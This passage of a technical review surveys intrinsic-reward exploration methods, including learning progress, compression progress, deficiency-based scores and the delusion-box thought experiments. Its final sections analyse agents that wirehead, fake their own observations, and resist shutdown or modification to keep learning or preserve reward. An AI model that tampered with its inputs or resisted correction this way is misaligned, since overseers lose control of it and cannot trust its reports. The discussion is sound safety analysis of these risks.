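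Learning progress should solve the problem, since static yields none on average, but a single measurement of progress can be far from that average. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tested this on a grid of 900 cells, each showing a picture of 200 black or white pixels. Half the pictures were fixed, and the rest changed at random on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the model of the agent that sought prediction error had an error of 7.11 on the fixed cells, about what a model would get by predicting 0.5 for every pixel. The agent that sought one-step learning progress reached 2.94, but an agent that wandered at random did better, at 2.35.

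### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use a second network to steady the measurement. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), has a dynamics model, which predicts the next observation, and an error model, which predicts how wrong the previous version of the dynamics model would have been. Schmidhuber's 1991 agent had a related component that learned to predict changes in its predictor. LPM works as follows:

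1. The agent observes, acts, and sees the next observation. The dynamics model predicts that observation from the previous observation and the action.
2. The agent averages the squared error over all pixels and takes the logarithm.
3. The error model receives the same observation and action, and estimates the log error that the dynamics model would have made before its latest update.
4. The intrinsic reward is this estimate minus the actual log error from step 2. The agent multiplies it by the bonus weight β, adds the extrinsic reward, and uses the total to improve its policy.
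5. The agent stores the transition in one memory and the log error in another, a queue of fixed size. Every N steps it retrains both networks.

The comparison depends on the timing of the last step. When retraining starts, the queue holds errors that the dynamics model made before the update. The error model learns to predict those errors while the dynamics model is retrained. For the next N steps, the agent can then compare the old and new versions of the dynamics model without keeping a copy of the old one. The agent receives no intrinsic reward until the queue is full.

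If the pattern's mean squared error falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the reward is ln 0.8 − ln 0.5, or 0.47. For static, the predicted old error and the actual new error are the same on average, so the reward averages zero. A drawback of the logarithm is that it makes the reward depend on the ratio of the errors rather than their difference. Reducing a negligible error from 0.001 to 0.0005 gives a reward of 0.69, more than the much larger improvement on the pattern.

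### What the theorems establish

Hou and colleagues relate this reward to the information gain about the model's parameters. Their theorem concerns an idealised reward r. To compute it, average the log error on the data over all parameter settings, weighted by their prior probability, then subtract the log error of the best-fitting setting. They assume that the log-likelihood of the data, the logarithm of the probability a setting gives them, equals −c times the log error plus a constant, where c is positive. They then prove that

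r ≥ information gain / c,

and that r is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, provided that different settings don't all fit the data equally well.

The proof of the inequality starts from the assumption, under which cr equals the best setting's log-likelihood minus the prior average of the log-likelihood. The best setting's log-likelihood is at least as high as the posterior average. The prior average is no higher than the logarithm of the prior average likelihood, because the logarithm is concave. Replacing both terms with these bounds gives exactly the information gain, so cr is at least as large as the information gain.

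Hou and colleagues call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, meaning that the two rise together, but a lower bound doesn't establish this. For example, with c = 1, base-2 logarithms and a model with only two possible settings, if the settings start out equally probable and one has nine times the error of the other, r is 1.58 and the information gain is 0.53 bits. If the agent is instead already 90% sure of the better setting and the other has a million times its error, r rises to 1.99 but the information gain falls to 0.15 bits.

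The assumptions are also restrictive. The analysis assumes independent Gaussian noise with the same variance everywhere, whereas a noisy television concentrates the noise in one place. It also assumes that the likelihood depends on the model only through the model's squared error. This fails for a gauge that reads +1 or −1 at random in one world and +2 or −2 in another. If the two worlds are equally likely, a single reading identifies the world and so yields 1 bit. But the best forecast is zero in both worlds, so the squared error doesn't fall and the agent measures no learning progress.

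LPM also departs from the theorem because it has only one dynamics model and averages over recent observations, while the theorem averages over possible parameter settings. A further theorem is supposed to show that the averaging is necessary, because comparing the new model with a single old one can give a negative reward even when the information gain is positive. The reward can be negative only if the old setting fits the data better than the new one. That is impossible if the new one is the best fit, as Hou and colleagues assume in their main case, but it can happen when training finds only an approximate best fit. They acknowledge that the theory is hard to extend beyond Gaussian noise and rely on experiments there.

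### Tests with and without noise

The first experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to the same image, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's reward fell to zero for both transitions after about 150 training steps. AMA, which subtracts estimated noise from prediction error, took about 400 steps and gave the two transitions different rewards until then. EDT, which rewards observations that are distant from earlier ones in the same episode, continued to give higher rewards for the random digits. At the start, LPM gave both transitions similar rewards, perhaps because a model can reduce its error on random digits by learning their average image. The test therefore shows that LPM quickly stops rewarding noise, but not that it initially gives the learnable transition a higher reward.

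The next test was a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 positions to visit and no extrinsic reward. Hou and colleagues ran it without noise, with a wall of flickering pixels, and with an idle action that replaced the agent's view with a random photograph (the television with a remote). Over ten runs, LPM visited an average of 1,434 positions with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the random photographs, more than any other method. Its average over all three versions was 1,347.6, which was 7.6% higher than the next best method's. That average implies that LPM visited about 1,269 positions without noise, just below EDT's 1,276.

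They also tried a standard control problem in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells. In the noisy version, one of the agent's controls could freeze the car and produce random observations. The table gives the mean percentage of cells visited over five runs, with one standard deviation.

| Method and what it rewards | Without noise | With noise |
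|---|---|---|
| LPM: learning progress | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 |
| Ensemble: disagreement between several models | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 |
| EDT: distance from earlier observations | 82.2 ± 13.6 | 53.5 ± 10.5 |
| EME: another distance-based bonus | 89.2 ± 3.4 | 32.5 ± 11.3 |
| RND: error in predicting a fixed random network | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 |
| AMA: prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 |
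| IDF: prediction error on features the agent controls | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 |

Without noise, four methods explored more than LPM. IDF, the remedy that removed the leaves, dropped from near the top to the bottom once the agent controlled the noise. Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but LPM's lead over the ensemble in the noisy setting is small compared with the spread between runs.

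On Atari games, where the agents also earned extrinsic reward, LPM had the best score in four of six comparisons. Adding noise, in the form of idle actions that produced random photographs, lowered LPM's score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and raised it by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the best score in Space Invaders without noise but lost its entire score with noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very sparse, LPM reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while the baselines needed at least 40 million to match it.

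The experiments support using LPM where the agent can generate noise. When there is no noise to avoid, agents with simpler rewards sometimes explore better.

### Late rewards and limited learners

An agent can measure progress only after it has learned something, so the reward comes late. With compression progress, the agent has to test the old compressor on its history, train a new one, and test that too. Schmidhuber notes that each stage may take many time steps, which makes it hard to work out which actions led to the reward.

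LPM gives a reward at every step, but the reward measures progress from the previous update. Suppose the error on the pattern has just fallen from 0.8 to 0.5 and can't fall further. If progress is the plain difference in error, the agent keeps receiving 0.3 for watching the pattern until the next update, although it has nothing left to learn. A progress-seeking agent may also leave a difficult subject too early if the error stays at 0.8 through a long period of study before it starts to fall.

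Bhaskara and Wang estimate how much error will remain after training and subtract that from the current error, so the reward reflects the progress still available. For the pattern, the reward is 0.3 before the update and zero afterwards. In their grid, they trained a separate network, the critic, to estimate the remaining error. By step 400, its estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true noise level. Their agent ended with an error of 1.86 on the fixed cells, compared with 2.35 for the random walk and 1.74 for an agent given the true noise level. The method addresses both the delay and the noisy measurement, though so far only in a small, simple environment.

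Learning progress depends on the learner as well as the world. Schmidhuber's example is the digits of π, which a short program can generate. A statistical model given only a limited run of digits can't predict the next one better than chance, so it gets no more reward from π than from random noise. Changing the learning rate can also alter the reward, because larger steps may improve the model more per update on the same data.

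Schmidhuber accepts this dependence, since he defines interestingness relative to an observer's knowledge and abilities. Bhaskara and Wang argue that it is efficient for a model with limited capacity to avoid what it can't learn. That is a good reason to use the reward to direct training, but a lack of progress is weak evidence that nothing remains to be learned, because a more capable model might learn a lot more.

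### Manufacturing progress

An agent might also earn reward for progress by forgetting and relearning. Suppose its error on the pattern rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while it watches something else, then falls back to 0.5 when it returns. If it measures progress only on what it is watching, it doesn't count the rise but receives a reward of 0.3 for the fall. It could repeat this indefinitely without knowing more than it did at the start.

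Compression progress prevents this if the agent keeps its full history and counts losses as well as gains. On a fixed history, the rewards from successive updates add up to the initial number of bits minus the final number, so a cycle that ends where it began yields no net reward. The drawback is that the agent has to test the model on everything it has stored.

Another way to handle forgetting makes the loophole larger. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue in *Why learning progress needs absolute values* that an agent should explore when its error rises as well as when it falls, because a rise may mean that the task has changed or that the agent has forgotten something. They therefore favour using the absolute value of the change in error. This usefully sends the agent back to skills it is losing, but an agent that tracked its error through the whole cycle would now earn 0.3 for forgetting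 and another 0.3 for relearning.

Compression progress has its own loophole, which involves data that is slow to compress. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, presents a thought experiment credited to Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program that turns a small number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Suppose an agent runs one with a 20-bit seed it hasn't seen and records 2²⁰ bits of output, just over a million. It can't find the pattern, so it has to store every bit. It then looks up the seed and replaces the sequence with the seed and the generator program, saving about a million bits. An exact Bayesian agent that knew the generator could gain at most 20 bits, the entropy of the seed, from the same sequence.

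The loophole depends on how the agent measures compressed size. If the measure ignores running time, the agent can store a short stretch of the sequence with a program that tries every seed until one matches. This already takes few bits, so looking up the seed saves almost nothing. If the measure includes the logarithm of the running time, Looks calculates that the saving grows only as the logarithm of the seed's length, or about four bits here. The loophole remains for agents without the computing power to try every seed, and compression progress is intended for agents with limited computing power.

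Looks suggests weighting data differently, with zero weight for pseudorandom sequences and more for things like books and faces. This closes the loophole, but the designer then has to specify which knowledge matters, and a general reward for learning was meant to make that unnecessary.

### Evidence from people

People seem to follow learning progress too, though not exclusively. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people played a game in which they guessed which foods various monsters liked. Players chose freely among four families of monsters for 250 rounds. Three families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth chose its food at random. A model that combined recent accuracy with the recent change in accuracy fitted most players' choices better than a model with either alone.

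Among players who chose mainly by progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who chose mainly by accuracy and preferred the families they got wrong. The researchers sorted players by their choices rather than assigning them strategies, so other differences between the players may explain part of the gap. Players who expected a test spent 37% of their rounds on the random family, which could not be learned, compared with 23% for those told to play as they liked.

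In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had people search a network of 61 pictures for cash prizes. Fifty of the pictures formed a region where moves led to random places. People who had found only the smallest prize kept exploring this region over four further searches, at a rate that did not fall. An agent seeking information gain would have explored it less as it learned how the region worked. A model that rewarded novelty, meaning visits to rarely seen pictures, explained their behaviour better.

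## Whether maximising these rewards yields the best evidence

Counting the tiles an agent visits or measuring the error of its final model doesn't show whether acting differently would have produced better evidence. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) examines this question for agents that maximise their intrinsic reward perfectly. If such an agent still ends up with a history that provides worse evidence than another would have, the cause is the reward rather than the training.

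They needed a standard for comparing histories that did not already favour one of the rewards, so they took one from statistics. Scoring histories in bits, for instance, would have favoured information gain.

### Imitating one experiment with another

In statistics, an experiment gives each possible world its own probabilities over results. Suppose the world is a hidden bit, 0 or 1, and two sensors report it. The good sensor is right 90% of the time and the poor one 70%. Someone with the good sensor can imitate the poor one, without knowing the bit, by flipping the reading at random one time in four, because 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7, but someone with the poor sensor cannot imitate the good one.

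If one experiment can imitate another like this, it is at least as useful for every decision, whatever the payoffs and the prior, because the decision maker could add the noise and then do whatever they would have done with the noisier result. The converse also holds, though it is harder to prove. If the first experiment cannot imitate the second, the second is more useful for some decision. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed an earlier restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) gives a short proof for the finite case. Many pairs of experiments cannot be ranked this way. For example, a rain gauge and a smoke detector help with different decisions, so neither can replace the other, even if one yields more bits of information.

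In 1964 the statistician Lucien Le Cam extended the comparison to imperfect imitations. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The deficiency of an experiment E for a target T is the error of the best imitation in the world where it does worst:

δ(E, T) = min over rules G [ max over worlds w of distance( G(E(w)), T(w) ) ].

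The rule G turns a result of E into an imitation of a result of T. G may use randomness, but it must be the same in every world. The poor sensor has a deficiency of 0.2 relative to the good one, because copying the poor sensor's reading gives an error of 0.2 in both worlds and no other rule does better.

The deficiency δ also limits how much a decision maker can lose by using the imitation in place of the target. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the best expected payoff falls by at most δ. Suppose both values of the hidden bit are equally likely and guessing it correctly gives a payoff of 1. The best expected payoff is then 0.9 with the good sensor and 0.7 with the poor one, so the loss is the full 0.2. Van Rooyen averages the imitation error over worlds according to a prior, whereas Viteri and colleagues use the worst world. This choice affects some of their results.

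### When one policy explores better than another

Following a policy for a fixed number of steps is also an experiment, with the history as its result. Let K(π, t) be the experiment of following policy π for t steps. Policy π explores at least as well as policy ρ if, for every length n,

δ( K(π, t), K(ρ, n) ) → 0 as t grows.

In every world, an agent following π can then imitate any stretch of ρ's history as accurately as required, if it collects data for long enough. If an agent following ρ cannot do the same for π's history, π strictly dominates ρ. A policy explores completely if it explores at least as well as every other policy.

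The imitated history starts at the beginning of the run, so the test can penalise an agent for a choice it can no longer make. This is stricter than the guarantee that Orseau and colleagues proved for the Kullback-Leibler agent, which concerns what would happen if the agent acted differently from its current position onwards. The test is lenient about time, however, because a policy that takes a thousand steps to find a fact counts as equal to one that finds it immediately.

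### The alarm

The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action permanently puts the machine in one of two modes. In inspection mode, the display shows whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches off. In play mode, the display stays on and shows coloured digits. The first display is entirely random. After that, the agent chooses the digit with a button, and a fair coin determines the colour. Display steps alternate with alarm steps, at which the agent in either mode hears whether the alarm is ringing. The agent already knows how the play display works, so it has nothing to learn from watching it.

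Inspection explores completely, because an agent that inspected can perfectly imitate the history of an agent that played. It copies its record of the alarm and generates the missing display with its own coin flips.

A playing agent cannot imitate the inspection report. Suppose it has listened through 1,000 alarm steps and heard nothing. That history is as likely in a world where the alarm never rings as in one where it rings at step 1,001. Any rule for imitating the report must therefore output "it will ring" with the same probability q in both worlds. The rule is wrong with probability q in the first world and 1 − q in the second, so its worst-case error probability is at least one half, which a fair coin flip achieves. Listening longer doesn't help, because the alarm could always ring later. A policy that inspects with probability s has a deficiency of (1 − s)/2 at every collection time.

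The imitation error of one half is for the worst-case world. The example's prior gives a probability of 1/2 to an alarm that never rings, 1/4 to one that rings at the first alarm step, 1/8 to one that rings at the second, and so on. After ten silent alarm steps, an agent with this prior gives a future alarm a probability of about 0.1%. Averaged over the prior, the imitation error shrinks to zero. Skipping inspection is therefore a lasting loss for someone who needs a reliable answer however long the alarm is delayed, but only a temporary one for someone who trusts the prior.

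### Rewards that favour the display

A count bonus gives a larger reward for observations the agent has seldom seen. In the version that Viteri and colleagues analyse, the bonus for an observation that has already occurred N times is 1/√(N + 1). The machine has four possible observations. After inspection, every later observation is "nothing happening", except possibly one alarm, so the bonus dwindles. The play display keeps the observations varied. Over 10,000 steps, the total bonus is at most 202 with inspection and at least 278 under the best play policy. For any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus skips inspection.

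The Shannon and Square rewards, which are higher for improbable observations, have the same effect for every discount factor between 0 and 1. The table shows the expected reward at three points in a run.

| Step | Shannon, inspect | Shannon, play | Square, inspect | Square, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 2 | 2 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Each later display step | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| First alarm step | 0.5 | 0.81 | −0.75 | −0.625 |

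The inspection report consists of the answer and a random colour, worth one bit each to the Shannon agent. A meaningless random display in play mode is also worth two bits, so the agent has no immediate reason to inspect, and later the coin flips make play the better choice. The alarm steps also favour skipping the report, because an agent that skipped it is less sure whether the alarm will ring, so it finds the outcome more surprising and earns more reward.

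Empowerment rewards control instead of surprise. It measures how much an agent's actions could influence a later observation, as the largest possible mutual information between the two. Mutual information is the average fall in uncertainty about one quantity from learning the other. In play mode the agent can choose between two digits, which gives one bit of empowerment whenever the action sequence ends at a display step. In inspection mode the display is off and the agent cannot affect the alarm, so its empowerment is zero after the first step. Every policy that maximises empowerment, whether discounted or averaged over the long run, therefore skips inspection, and the agent keeps controlling a display from which it can learn nothing.

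Three other failures cannot be blamed on the prior, because they occur in examples with only two possible worlds. In each example, one action reveals which world the agent is in.

- The maximum occupancy principle rewards unpredictable actions and unpredictable transitions. The agent can read the unknown bit, which has a certain outcome in any given world, or move at random to one of two other states. Its reward is highest when all three outcomes are equally likely, so it reads the bit only a third of the time and has a deficiency of one third.
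- State-visitation entropy rewards an agent for spreading its time evenly over states. The revealing action always leads to the same state in a given world. The agent chooses a random state instead and has a deficiency of one half.
- *Diversity Is All You Need*, a method for learning skills without a task reward, gives an agent a random skill label and rewards behaviour that makes the label easy to identify. Only one of the two skills in the example can use the revealing action, so the agent learns the bit at most half the time.

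An agent that maximises an ideal form of compression progress can also miss a revealing button if the designer fixes the compressor without knowing which button that is.

### Why the information total ties

An agent that maximises information gain avoids the display, since its random colours carry no information about the alarm. Inspection yields one bit immediately, and the first alarm step adds half a bit on average. Without inspection, the agent has gained only 0.81 bits by then. Every policy that maximises information gain inspects, for any finite horizon and for any discount factor between 0 and 1.

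If the agent adds up its information gain forever without discounting, however, all policies earn the same total. The prior has an entropy of two bits. An agent that inspects gains one bit at once and the other by listening for the alarm, while an agent that plays gains both bits by listening. The playing agent always has some uncertainty left, but the average amount approaches zero, so its total also approaches two bits. Because every policy maximises the total, a maximising policy can have any deficiency from zero to one half.

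A discount factor of 0.999999 is therefore enough to make inspection the only best choice, and removing the discount makes the agent indifferent. But discounting can cause the opposite mistake when the better evidence arrives late. Suppose one action reveals one bit immediately and nothing afterwards, while another reveals both that bit and a second one after ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the early bit is worth 1 and the two late bits are worth 0.70 together. The agent takes the early bit and never learns the other, although the slower policy strictly dominates. An undiscounted total would favour the slower policy.

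### Three bits in stages against four at once

Information gain is only one way to measure how far an agent's beliefs move. Three others use the differences between old and new probabilities directly:

Brier: Σ ( new(w) − old(w) )²

Hellinger: Σ ( √new(w) − √old(w) )²

Absolute: Σ | new(w) − old(w) |.

The Brier reward comes from a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts, and Orseau and colleagues introduced the Hellinger and Absolute rewards for knowledge-seeking agents. In the alarm example, none of the three gives any reward for noise. Even without discounting, inspection scores highest under Hellinger and Absolute, whereas all policies tie under information gain and Brier.

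A second example reverses their standing. There are sixteen equally likely worlds, one for each string of four bits. The agent's first action is either "full", which reveals all four bits at once, or "partial", which reveals the first three bits over three steps and leaves the fourth hidden forever. The undiscounted totals are:

| Reward | Full | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
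| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3.00 |

Under the Absolute reward, the full action raises the true world's probability from 1/16 to 1, a change of 15/16, and lowers the other fifteen by a total of 15/16, giving a reward of 1.88. Each step of the partial action eliminates half the remaining worlds, so the eliminated worlds lose a total probability of 1/2 and the surviving worlds gain 1/2. Each step therefore gives a reward of 1 however many worlds remain, and the three steps give 3. A single update can never give more than 2, so the Absolute reward favours learning over several updates. The Hellinger reward has the same fault to a lesser degree. Both still favour the partial action with any discount factor of 0.9 or more.

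An agent that chose "partial" has to guess the fourth bit, so its deficiency for "full" is one half. This is consistent with the guarantee about predicting actions not taken, because once the agent has chosen "partial", no action reveals the fourth bit, and the agent has no later experiment about it to predict.

Information gain and Brier avoid the fault because their expected totals depend only on the agent's beliefs at the start and end. Each reward is based on a fixed score for a set of beliefs, which is negative entropy for information gain and Σ p(w)² for Brier. The expected reward from an update is the expected rise in this score. The intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added, so taking more steps to reach the same beliefs doesn't increase the expected total. With the Hellinger and Absolute rewards, the intermediate values don't cancel.

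### What holds for finitely many worlds

Viteri and colleagues turn this property into a general guarantee. Let Ψ be a continuous, strictly convex score for beliefs, meaning that a mixture of two different sets of beliefs always scores less than the average of their scores. Define a policy's value as the limit of

average Ψ(beliefs after t steps) − Ψ(prior)

as t grows. If there are finitely many worlds and the prior gives each a positive probability, a strictly better explorer always has a strictly higher value. Undiscounted information gain and Brier reward both qualify. If some available policy explores completely, then only policies that do so maximise the value. The theorem doesn't require that any policy be able to identify the actual world.

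The proof works by reversing an imitation. If one policy's history can imitate another's and the two have nearly equal values, the imitation must discard very little evidence about the world, so we can use Bayes' rule to reconstruct the original history with a small average error. If the least likely world has probability a, an average error of ε means an error of at most ε/a in any world. For example, with sixteen equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.016 in any of them.

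That last step fails for the alarm. Its possible delays have probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, with no smallest value, so the average error can be tiny even when the error in a very unlikely world is large. The guarantee extends to some infinite sets of worlds, provided that the set contains its own limits and the prior has finite entropy. The set of alarm worlds doesn't contain its own limits. As the delay grows, the worlds approach a machine that reports that the alarm will ring but never rings it, and that machine is not in the set.

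### A score for any set of worlds

A more direct approach is to score a policy by its imitation errors. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any set of worlds, finite or not, there is an endless list of target experiments T₁, T₂, … that is enough to detect every difference in exploration. Each target consists of following some policy for a fixed number of steps. Let ℓ_j be the error that remains when a policy imitates target T_j after unlimited collection. With positive weights w_j that add up to one, the score is

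J = 1 − Σ w_j ℓ_j.

A strict improvement in exploration lowers at least one error and raises none, so it always raises the score. Only inspection gets the maximum score of 1 in the alarm example, and only the full action gets it in the four-bit example.

A perfect score is not always possible. Suppose the agent's first action reveals one of two unknown bits and makes the other permanently unavailable. If it reads the first bit with probability s, its errors are (1 − s)/2 for the first bit and s/2 for the second. No choice of s dominates another, so the best choice depends on the weights in the score. The agent must choose before it knows which bit it will need. *Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) analyses the easier case of a decision maker who learns the problem first and can then choose the relevant source.

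There is also no general way to calculate the score. The proof uses an agent that can reveal an unknown bit at any time or keep waiting. For any computer program, there is a policy that simulates one step of the program each turn and reveals the bit only if the program halts. If the program halts, the policy explores as well as one that reveals the bit immediately, because the test ignores delay. If the program never halts, the policy is no better than waiting forever. An algorithm that could calculate the score of every computable policy to any accuracy could therefore determine which programs halt, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

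This limit applies to any measure that never ranks a better explorer below a worse one and that ranks revealing the bit above waiting forever. The undiscounted information total meets both conditions in this two-world example, so the limit applies to it too. Restricting the policies or fixing a deadline can make the calculation possible.

### Two tests of the idea

To test a practical version, Viteri and colleagues used deadlines of a few steps and 22 sets of four or eight possible worlds. Seven sets involved noisy sensors, delays or irreversible choices, and the other fifteen had randomly generated rules. The agent had two possible actions and two observations at each step. A deterministic plan for three steps needs an action for each of seven situations, so there are 2⁷ = 128 plans. One new objective minimised the average error in imitating these plans, and another minimised the largest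 error. They then evaluated the policies on the hardest of the 32,768 plans for four steps, none of which had been used to choose the policies.

The objective based on average error had a lower evaluation error than the Brier reward in 18 of the 22 sets, with two ties and two losses. The one based on the largest error did better than the Brier reward in 19, with one tie and two losses. These results are less impressive than they look, because the new objectives minimised the same kind of error that the evaluation measured, and because the researchers designed the analysis after inspecting the cases.

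The wins don't show that the Brier policies collected strictly worse evidence either. With finitely many worlds and a fixed deadline, a policy that maximises the Brier reward cannot be strictly worse than another in Blackwell's sense. The researchers directly compared 88 pairs of policies from the new and the Brier-based objectives. In 84 pairs, neither history could be used to simulate the other, and in the other four they were equivalent. The methods mostly led to different compromises about what to learn.

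How the errors are combined also made a difference. The researchers took one average-error policy from each set and looked for a policy that minimised the largest three-step error while earning at least as much Brier reward. The new policy did better on the four-step evaluation in 15 sets, tied in one and did worse in six. Allowing more steps changed the ranking again. The researchers counted the sets in which a method's history could imitate six fixed three-step histories to within 0.02. With four steps, the count was six for the Brier reward and four for each new objective. With five steps, it was 10 for the Brier reward, 14 for the average-error objective and 16 for the largest-error objective.

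Some of these failures came from an arbitrary choice between policies with equal information reward. In one set, the first action determined which of two noisy bits the agent could observe from then on. The planner's information-gain policy always observed the same bit, and its error in imitating a more balanced history was 0.236. Randomising the first action removed the error without measurably reducing the information gained.

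The new objective did worse on an earlier benchmark, which used ten sets of four worlds and minimised a weighted error over sixteen targets. The evaluation measured how accurately someone with the agent's history could guess yes-or-no facts about the world. Against the Brier reward, the new objective had no wins, five ties and five losses, and it failed a test of broad benefit that the researchers had specified beforehand. This benchmark is closer to what a user might want from exploration. On the current evidence, the Brier reward is at least as good a practical choice.

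### Exact maximisers and learning agents

In all these calculations, the planner knows the possible worlds and the exact probabilities in each, and has enough computing power to find the best policy. A reinforcement learner usually has neither this knowledge nor this computing power. It may also gather evidence during training that the final policy would never collect, especially if it can restart the environment many times. Training on a reward could therefore be useful even if its optimal policy is poor, and some rewards with good optimal policies could be too hard to maximise.

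Whether maximising empowerment leads an agent to learn can depend on what it already knows. The alarm agent already knows how its buttons affect the display, so it can maximise its control without learning anything. An agent that doesn't know the effects of its actions may have to explore to gain control. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) tested a reward inspired by empowerment and found promising signs that it encourages exploration, but the evidence wasn't enough to establish it as an alternative to information gain.

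In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) compared six intrinsic rewards in simulated agents that started with no knowledge of their environment and estimated its transition probabilities as they went. With few exceptions, information gain worked best for finding every state and for building an accurate model, while novelty worked best for visiting states evenly. The results depended heavily on the environment, but a combination of the two rewards always came close to the best performance. The novelty reward works much like the count bonus that fails on the alarm, but an agent that can keep moving around its environment loses less from an uninformative first step than one that sets the machine's mode permanently.

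Agents trained in complex environments can also fall far short of the optimum. *What Can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* (2023) compared people and trained agents in Crafter, an open-ended survival game. In both groups, higher scores on the information-based objectives were correlated with more successful exploration. But every agent scored significantly below adult players on those objectives, and the gap was especially large for information gain.

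## What an agent that wanted only knowledge would do

Trained agents are so far from optimal that their behaviour reveals little about what a highly capable knowledge seeker would do. Theorists have instead used thought experiments to ask whether such an agent would deceive itself and how it would treat people.

### The delusion box

An agent in the real world can usually interfere with its own inputs, for instance by taping a photograph over its camera. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this with a hypothetical device called the delusion box, which can change each observation from the outside world before the agent sees it. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. At each step the agent chooses an action in the outside world and a program for the box.

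Ring and Orseau asked which agents would use the box to cheat. They assumed that each agent has unlimited computing power and has explored enough to assign a high probability, P, to the box's existence. They also assumed at first that nothing can damage the agent.

A reward maximiser programs the box to show it the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let r be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Cheating is worth at least P per step, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Not cheating is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the maximum when there is no box. The agent therefore cheats once

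P > 1 / (2 − r).

If r is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. This behaviour is called wireheading, after experiments in which rats could stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains.

A goal seeker scores 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose two observations would satisfy the goal, but getting them honestly takes ten steps. If P is the probability that faking them works, faking is worth at least P/4 and the honest route at most 1/1024, so the agent cheats if P is above 1/256. The argument holds only if the designer defined the goal by what the agent observes and the honest route is slower than the fake one.

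A prediction seeker scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly. The number of errors it makes while learning a fact is roughly −log₂ of the fact's prior probability. Learning exactly which world it is in takes about 1,000 errors if that world has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Learning that its world contains a box that can replace its observations takes only about 20 errors if all such worlds have a combined prior of 2⁻²⁰. The agent then programs the box to show something predictable and never sees the outside world again. The reward maximiser uses the box to replace only its reward, so it can still see everything else.

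The knowledge seeker in this model tries to rule out as many worlds as it can. Its score is minus the total prior probability of all worlds consistent with its history. Suppose there are sixteen equally likely worlds, each with a delusion box, that differ only in four hidden bits. If the agent spends four steps looking at zeros it programmed the box to show, it rules out no worlds and scores −1. Reading the hidden bits instead would rule out fifteen worlds and score −1/16, so the agent leaves the box alone.

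In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau gave the intuition behind this: an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put into the environment. He suspected, but was not sure, that knowledge seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

### Self-deception and safety

Ring and Orseau deliberately called their results "statements" supported by "arguments". *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) likewise notes that the arguments aren't complete proofs. The statement about the knowledge seeker is only that an idealised agent, which already knows which world it is in when it plans, won't consistently use the box. Ring and Orseau expected an agent that is still learning to behave similarly.

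The 2011 agent's attraction to noise is another weakness, which Orseau told Muehlhauser one could well call self-delusion. The Kullback-Leibler agent doesn't share it.

An agent with limited computing power may also be unable to predict what its own program will produce, in which case it doesn't know what it is putting into the environment. It could then load the box with a pseudorandom generator and exploit the same loophole as a compression-progress agent. Practical approximations to knowledge seeking may therefore be more prone to self-deception than the ideal agent.

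Ring and Orseau next allowed the environment to change the agent's code. In a simplified case, a reward maximiser with a delusion box is then equivalent to an agent whose only goal is to survive, because it gets the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact. The knowledge seeker also tries to survive, since a broken agent can't choose informative actions, but survival alone doesn't meet its goal, which is to keep learning about the world.

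Ring and Orseau (2011) concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for artificial general intelligence, because it behaves as its designer intended. That is an advantage over an agent that subverts its own goal, but it doesn't make the agent safe, because the goal gives no weight to anyone's welfare. The agent also has a reason to resist being switched off or modified if that would reduce what it learns.

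The reward maximiser isn't safe either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI that could tamper with its reward would have a strong incentive to preserve itself and to deceive people. But designers don't have to abandon reward to prevent wireheading. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the true reward from the reward the agent observes, which the agent may have corrupted, and looks for a way to keep the agent pursuing the true one.

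### Musk's argument from curiosity

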